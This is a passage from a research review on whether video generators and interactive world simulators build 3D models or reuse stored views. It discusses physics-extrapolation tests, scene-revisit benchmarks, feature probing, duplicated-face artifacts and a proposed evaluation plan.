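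Khanbayov and Kurban could compare the two ideas for eight combinations of generator and physical system, and both ideas predicted badly in all eight. The random seed, which sets the noise that a generator starts from, often determined the result, and the evidence for this was strong in five of the eight. With one seed, objects in CogVideoX's videos fell at about 11.4 metres per second squared for every requested acceleration from 5 to 15. With another, they fell at about 7.1.

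This is weaker evidence about mechanism than Kang and colleagues' experiment, because the generators were prompted in words. A generator that doesn't follow the prompt would behave this way even if it could continue a visible motion correctly. However, Khanbayov and Kurban gave one generator, DynamiCrafter, a middle frame as well as the first, and its objects then barely fell. Ten of the 18 combinations produced no usable motion, and newer versions of these generators exist.

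Their result shows that error curves can mislead about how a model fails. A generator that always produces 11.4 m/s² is wrong by 16% when the request is Earth's 9.8, by 54% when it is 25, and by 612% when it is 1.6. The error grows with distance from the familiar value, as the stored-views account predicts, even though the output never changes. Plotting the value the generator produced, separately for each seed, avoids this mistake.

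*PhysMaster* (2025) is more optimistic, describing a component, trained first on free fall, that improves a generator's physics in scenes governed by other laws. The way such an improvement is measured matters a lot, because in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, a vision-language model's ratings of how realistic the clips looked had almost no correlation with how well the motion fitted a physical law. The model gave the top score to a clip that dissolved into noise and the bottom score to a clip of a clean fall. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), citing Kang and colleagues among others, still describes video models as struggling to extrapolate simple mechanics.

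### Leaving a scene and coming back

Interactive simulators allow a more direct test of 3D knowledge. A user looks at a street, turns away and turns back, and the street should be the same. Similarity between the first frame and the frame on return is an unreliable score for this test, because a video in which hardly anything moves scores high even if the model has no memory of the scene.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing frames within one video. They take the similarity $s$ of the pair of frames on return, of ordinary pairs about equally far apart in time, and of pairs a few frames apart, and calculate

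$$\frac{s_{\text{return}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{nearby}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

If the similarity is 0.8 for the pair on return, 0.6 for ordinary pairs and 0.9 for neighbouring frames, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.67. In a nearly frozen video, ordinary pairs are as similar as the pair on return, so the numerator is close to zero. Gu and colleagues tested seven models on 100 starting scenes with three routes each. The best, DreamX-World-Memo, scored 0.706, and the weakest scored 0.016. WonderWorld, a separate system that stores an explicit 3D scene and renders it, scored 1.510. The score can exceed 1 because rendering the same stored scene twice from the same camera gives the same picture, while even neighbouring frames differ a little when the camera moves.

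The four best video models all look up stored material when they draw a new frame, and three of them choose stored frames by how much their field of view overlaps with the new one. The models also differ in size and training, so the ranking doesn't prove that the lookup is what helps. The benchmark can't show whether a system builds a 3D model or reuses stored views, because it counts a return only when the camera comes back to within a metre and 5 degrees of an earlier pose, and a system could do well there by replaying the old frame. Revisit-Bench, described in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), has the same limitation, since its camera retraces a real path backwards through 300 filmed scenes. One version makes the camera continue for 32 steps after it returns, which catches models that simply stop there.

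*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) added tests in which the camera returns to a target from a new position. The team recorded 600 camera paths through 33 computer-generated scenes. Each model received the true recording up to the moment of return and generated only the last stretch, so its own earlier mistakes could not affect the result. On some paths, the camera came back to a view it had already recorded. On others, it filmed a target, moved while the target was out of sight, and then turned to face it from the new position. The table gives averages over six open models. Content similarity is computed from DINOv2 features, and 1 means identical. The angle is how far around the target the camera had moved.

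| | Old view, after turning | Old view, after moving | New view, about 45° | About 90° | About 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content similarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Depth error | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Most of the drop in performance occurs between old views and new ones, and increasing the angle from 45 to 135 degrees adds little. The textbook result would have been a steady decline with angle for stored views and no decline for a 3D model. Lilova and colleagues also found that small turns reduced performance the most when networks matched image patches. One possible explanation is that a stored view helps only within a narrow range of angles, and 45 degrees is already outside it.

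The scores may also have reached a floor. On a subset of 48 paths covering both old and new views, Si and colleagues gave the models only the last frame before the return. Content similarity averaged 0.48, against 0.66 with the whole recording. The models do use earlier frames, but a model that remembered nothing would still score well above zero. A nearly flat curve at 0.6 could therefore mean that the models do about equally badly at every angle. Tests at 5, 10 and 20 degrees would show where the loss happens.

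One of the six models, Matrix-Game 3.5, has an explicit 3D memory. It estimates the depth of earlier frames, places image patches in 3D space and projects them into the new view. Its depth error on new views was the lowest of the six (0.44, against 0.51 for its predecessor), but its content similarity was much lower than its predecessor's (0.57 against 0.75). So the 3D memory seems to preserve layout better than content, at least in this model. When Matrix-Game 3.5 had to generate the whole journey itself, its geometry score was 0.53 out of 1 on old views and 0.13 on new ones. Its memory then consisted of its own frames, and a depth estimated from a faulty frame puts the patch in the wrong place.

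Google's Genie 3, which Si and colleagues could test only on whole journeys, did best, with a geometry score of 0.82 on old views and 0.52 on new ones. On new views, it scored 0.74 when the camera faced a target from a new position, but 0.30 when the camera moved forward and then looked back. Looking back shows the far sides of things and the area behind the starting point, which no frame had shown, so even a perfect 3D model of everything recorded would have to invent that area. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave these scores, and it agreed with people's preferences on geometry in only 62% of comparisons for the look-back routes.

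Steering errors can also account for part of a low score. In one case HY-WorldPlay, another of the six, drew the right ruins but ended up about 24 degrees short of the view the camera commands called for.

### 3D structure in the features of video generators

Video generators may fail on return because they never work out the layout, or because they work it out and then lose it. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* supports the second explanation for at least some generators. A four-layer probe predicted 3D points in a shared coordinate frame, depths and camera positions from frozen features for four frames of a real video. On videos of single objects, the average point error was 0.284 with features from the generator WAN2.1-14B, 0.262 with those from Fast3R, which had learned 3D reconstruction directly, and 0.559 with those from DINOv2. On large, cluttered scenes, the errors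 were 1.051, 1.379 and 2.814, respectively.

Fast3R, the network trained on 3D data, was trained on the object videos but not the scenes. It therefore did better than the generator on familiar material and worse on unfamiliar material, although the generator had trained only on ordinary video. The probe could compare the four frames itself, so it may have worked out some of the geometry, but DINOv2's features did far worse with the same probe. The reference answers came from VGGT rather than from measurement, so any mistake that VGGT makes regularly was scored as correct.

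In this test, the generator's features came from frames it could process together. When the camera returns to a street, the frames that showed it may have dropped out of the generator's memory minutes earlier. A generator can therefore relate the frames still in its memory quite well and yet draw a different street.

### Animals with several faces

Early text-to-3D systems could produce objects with duplicated faces even though they had a 3D model, so duplicated faces do not show that a system lacks one. DreamFusion, a 2022 system from Google, started from a random 3D shape and rendered it from a random direction. It then used an image generator to work out how to change the rendering to fit the prompt better, adjusted the shape, and repeated these steps thousands of times. Every picture of the finished object came from a single shape, so the views always agreed, but that shape could still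 be a dog with a face on the front and another on the back.

The fault lay in the image generator, which had learned from photographs that mostly show animals from the front. Suppose that 80% of corgi photographs show the face and 5% show the back of the head. When the system renders the corgi from behind, a rendering with a face is 16 times as typical of corgi photographs as the correct one, so the system adds a face. DreamFusion added words such as "back view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's direction, but this helped only as far as the image generator followed those words. The image generator had learned which views are common, and it was supervising a component that held a complete 3D shape.

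In *MVGBench*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that generate several pictures of one object. They divided each model's pictures into two groups, built a 3D reconstruction from each group, and measured how much the reconstructions differed. This is a sensible way to detect views that disagree without a correct answer to compare with, but a dog with two faces would pass. Xie and colleagues note that a set of blank white pictures would pass too, so they also had a vision-language model check the object's class, colour and style. That check would miss the second face, because every picture still shows a dog. Counting the faces that appear as the camera makes a full circle would catch the problem.

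Views can also agree because of information given to the network, rather than geometry it has learned. Cheng and colleagues raised the consistency of objects across their simulator's six cameras from 78.9% to 84.5%, which they attribute to giving the generator descriptions of each object's appearance. A detailed description of a red lorry helps the six images of it agree, even without a shared 3D model.

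### A robot whose camera has moved

Suppose a robot has learned to reach for a cup from pictures taken by one fixed camera, and someone then moves the camera 10 degrees around the centre of the table. By the formula for a turn in depth, a cup 20 cm beyond the centre shifts sideways by $20\sin 10^\circ$, or 3.5 cm, while a cup 20 cm to the side shifts by only 0.3 cm. A robot that has learned which reach goes with each image position would miss the first cup and pick up the second.

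A robot with a perfect 3D model could make the same mistake. It would know where the cup is relative to the camera, but if it assumes the camera hasn't moved, its reach would also miss by 3.5 cm. A drop in performance after a camera move is therefore poor evidence against a 3D model unless the robot receives the new camera position or can see its own arm in the picture. Given that information, a robot with a 3D model should recover at every angle, while one that relies on stored views should get worse as the camera moves further.

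Success rates make the comparison even harder because they don't show how smoothly the error grows. If the gripper tolerates an error of 2 cm, the robot in this example picks up the far cup every time until the camera has moved by almost 6 degrees, and never after that. Researchers should therefore record how far the robot missed by.

*ACWM-Phys* (2026) tests world models that predict the video that follows an action, such as pushing cubes or pouring water. The models did well under their training conditions and worse under new ones, for example when a cube had to end up in an untrained part of the table or when the scene held four or more cubes. They generalized better on tasks with simple rigid motion than on those with cloth, particles or complicated contact. None of these changes moved the camera, so the results suggest that a robot's predictions could fail for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.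 A test that moves the camera therefore needs a baseline with the camera in its original position.

### An evaluation plan

The plan below is for an interactive simulator that accepts camera commands. A program generates 200 bent wires that nobody has ever photographed and chooses 200 ordinary chairs. For each object, the simulator receives two short clips filmed at eye level from directions 60 degrees apart, which is enough to determine the depths of a wire. It then has to draw the object from one of eight positions:

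- one of the two directions already shown;
- halfway between them;
- 10, 30 and 60 degrees past one of them, on the same circle;
- 10, 30 and 60 degrees above that same direction.

The last six positions use moves of the same size on both axes. The wires and chairs differ in familiarity. A patterned floor shows where the camera actually ended up, which separates steering errors from memory errors. For each drawing, the program renders the correct object, two similar objects and the mirror image from the camera's actual position, then checks which is closest to the drawing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 200 objects in each condition and accuracy around 80%, a gap of 10 percentage points between two positions is about 2.5 standard errors.

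The score for the direction already shown comes first, as in Frey's test. The other scores are worth interpreting only if this one is above about 90%.

In other trials, the two clips show different objects, or all the frames but one show the same object. No drawing is correct in these trials, so the researchers run each one with five seeds and measure how closely the five drawings agree. They include the trials with one foreign frame because automatic checks handle this case poorly. Paul and colleagues tried two dozen ways of scoring the consistency of a set of pictures. When one picture came from another scene, the best method gave these sets a worse average score than real sets at only 71% of the set sizes tested.

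| Trials | Stored views | 3D model | Learned geometry with strong expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, same circle | Steady, because training videos cover it | Steady until unseen parts matter | Steady |
| Chairs, from above | Falls, because few videos show this | Steady until unseen parts matter | Steady for ordinary chairs, worse for odd ones |
| Wires, either axis | Falls with distance | Steady | Worse than chairs at every angle |
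| Clips of two different objects | Copies whichever clip is nearer | Drawings disagree, or the system reports a failure | Drawings agree on one detailed object |

The most informative comparison is between the first three rows. If the network relies on stored views, the axis should matter for chairs but not for wires, because the training videos contain no views of these wires on either axis. A 3D model would not easily produce that combination. The plan is less good at distinguishing a 3D model from a linear combination of views that mixes both coordinates.

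### Why success on objects may not carry over

A simulator could pass every part of this plan and still get motion wrong. Pictures show a wire's shape, but mostly not its weight or stiffness. Some geometric facts are also too fine to read from an image. Kang and colleagues' generators made mistakes about whether a ball would pass through a gap when the two differed in size by about a pixel. A generator could also learn how balls fall without learning what the back of a chair looks like. To make claims about dynamics, researchers would have to repeat the plan with speed or gravity in place of angle.

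More data can also remove a failure without changing what causes it. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained generators on scenes with four objects chosen from eight kinds, then had people judge clips of combinations left out of training. The judges found 67% of these clips physically wrong when the training set had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60. Cheng and colleagues report that a detection system trained on 50,000 real driving clips found only 1.0% of lorries loaded with trees, which are rare on the road. Adding 500 generated clips of such lorries raised this to 69.7%, with almost no change on ordinary traffic. The detector presumably works the same way as before but now has the right examples.

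Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two copies of one simulator on the same number of video clips, with the camera rising by up to 20 degrees in the first set and up to 40 in the second. If the first copy starts to fail soon after 20 degrees and the second soon after 40, the second copy's extra range came from its training data. A simulator that had learned how an object's shape determines its views should keep working past both limits.
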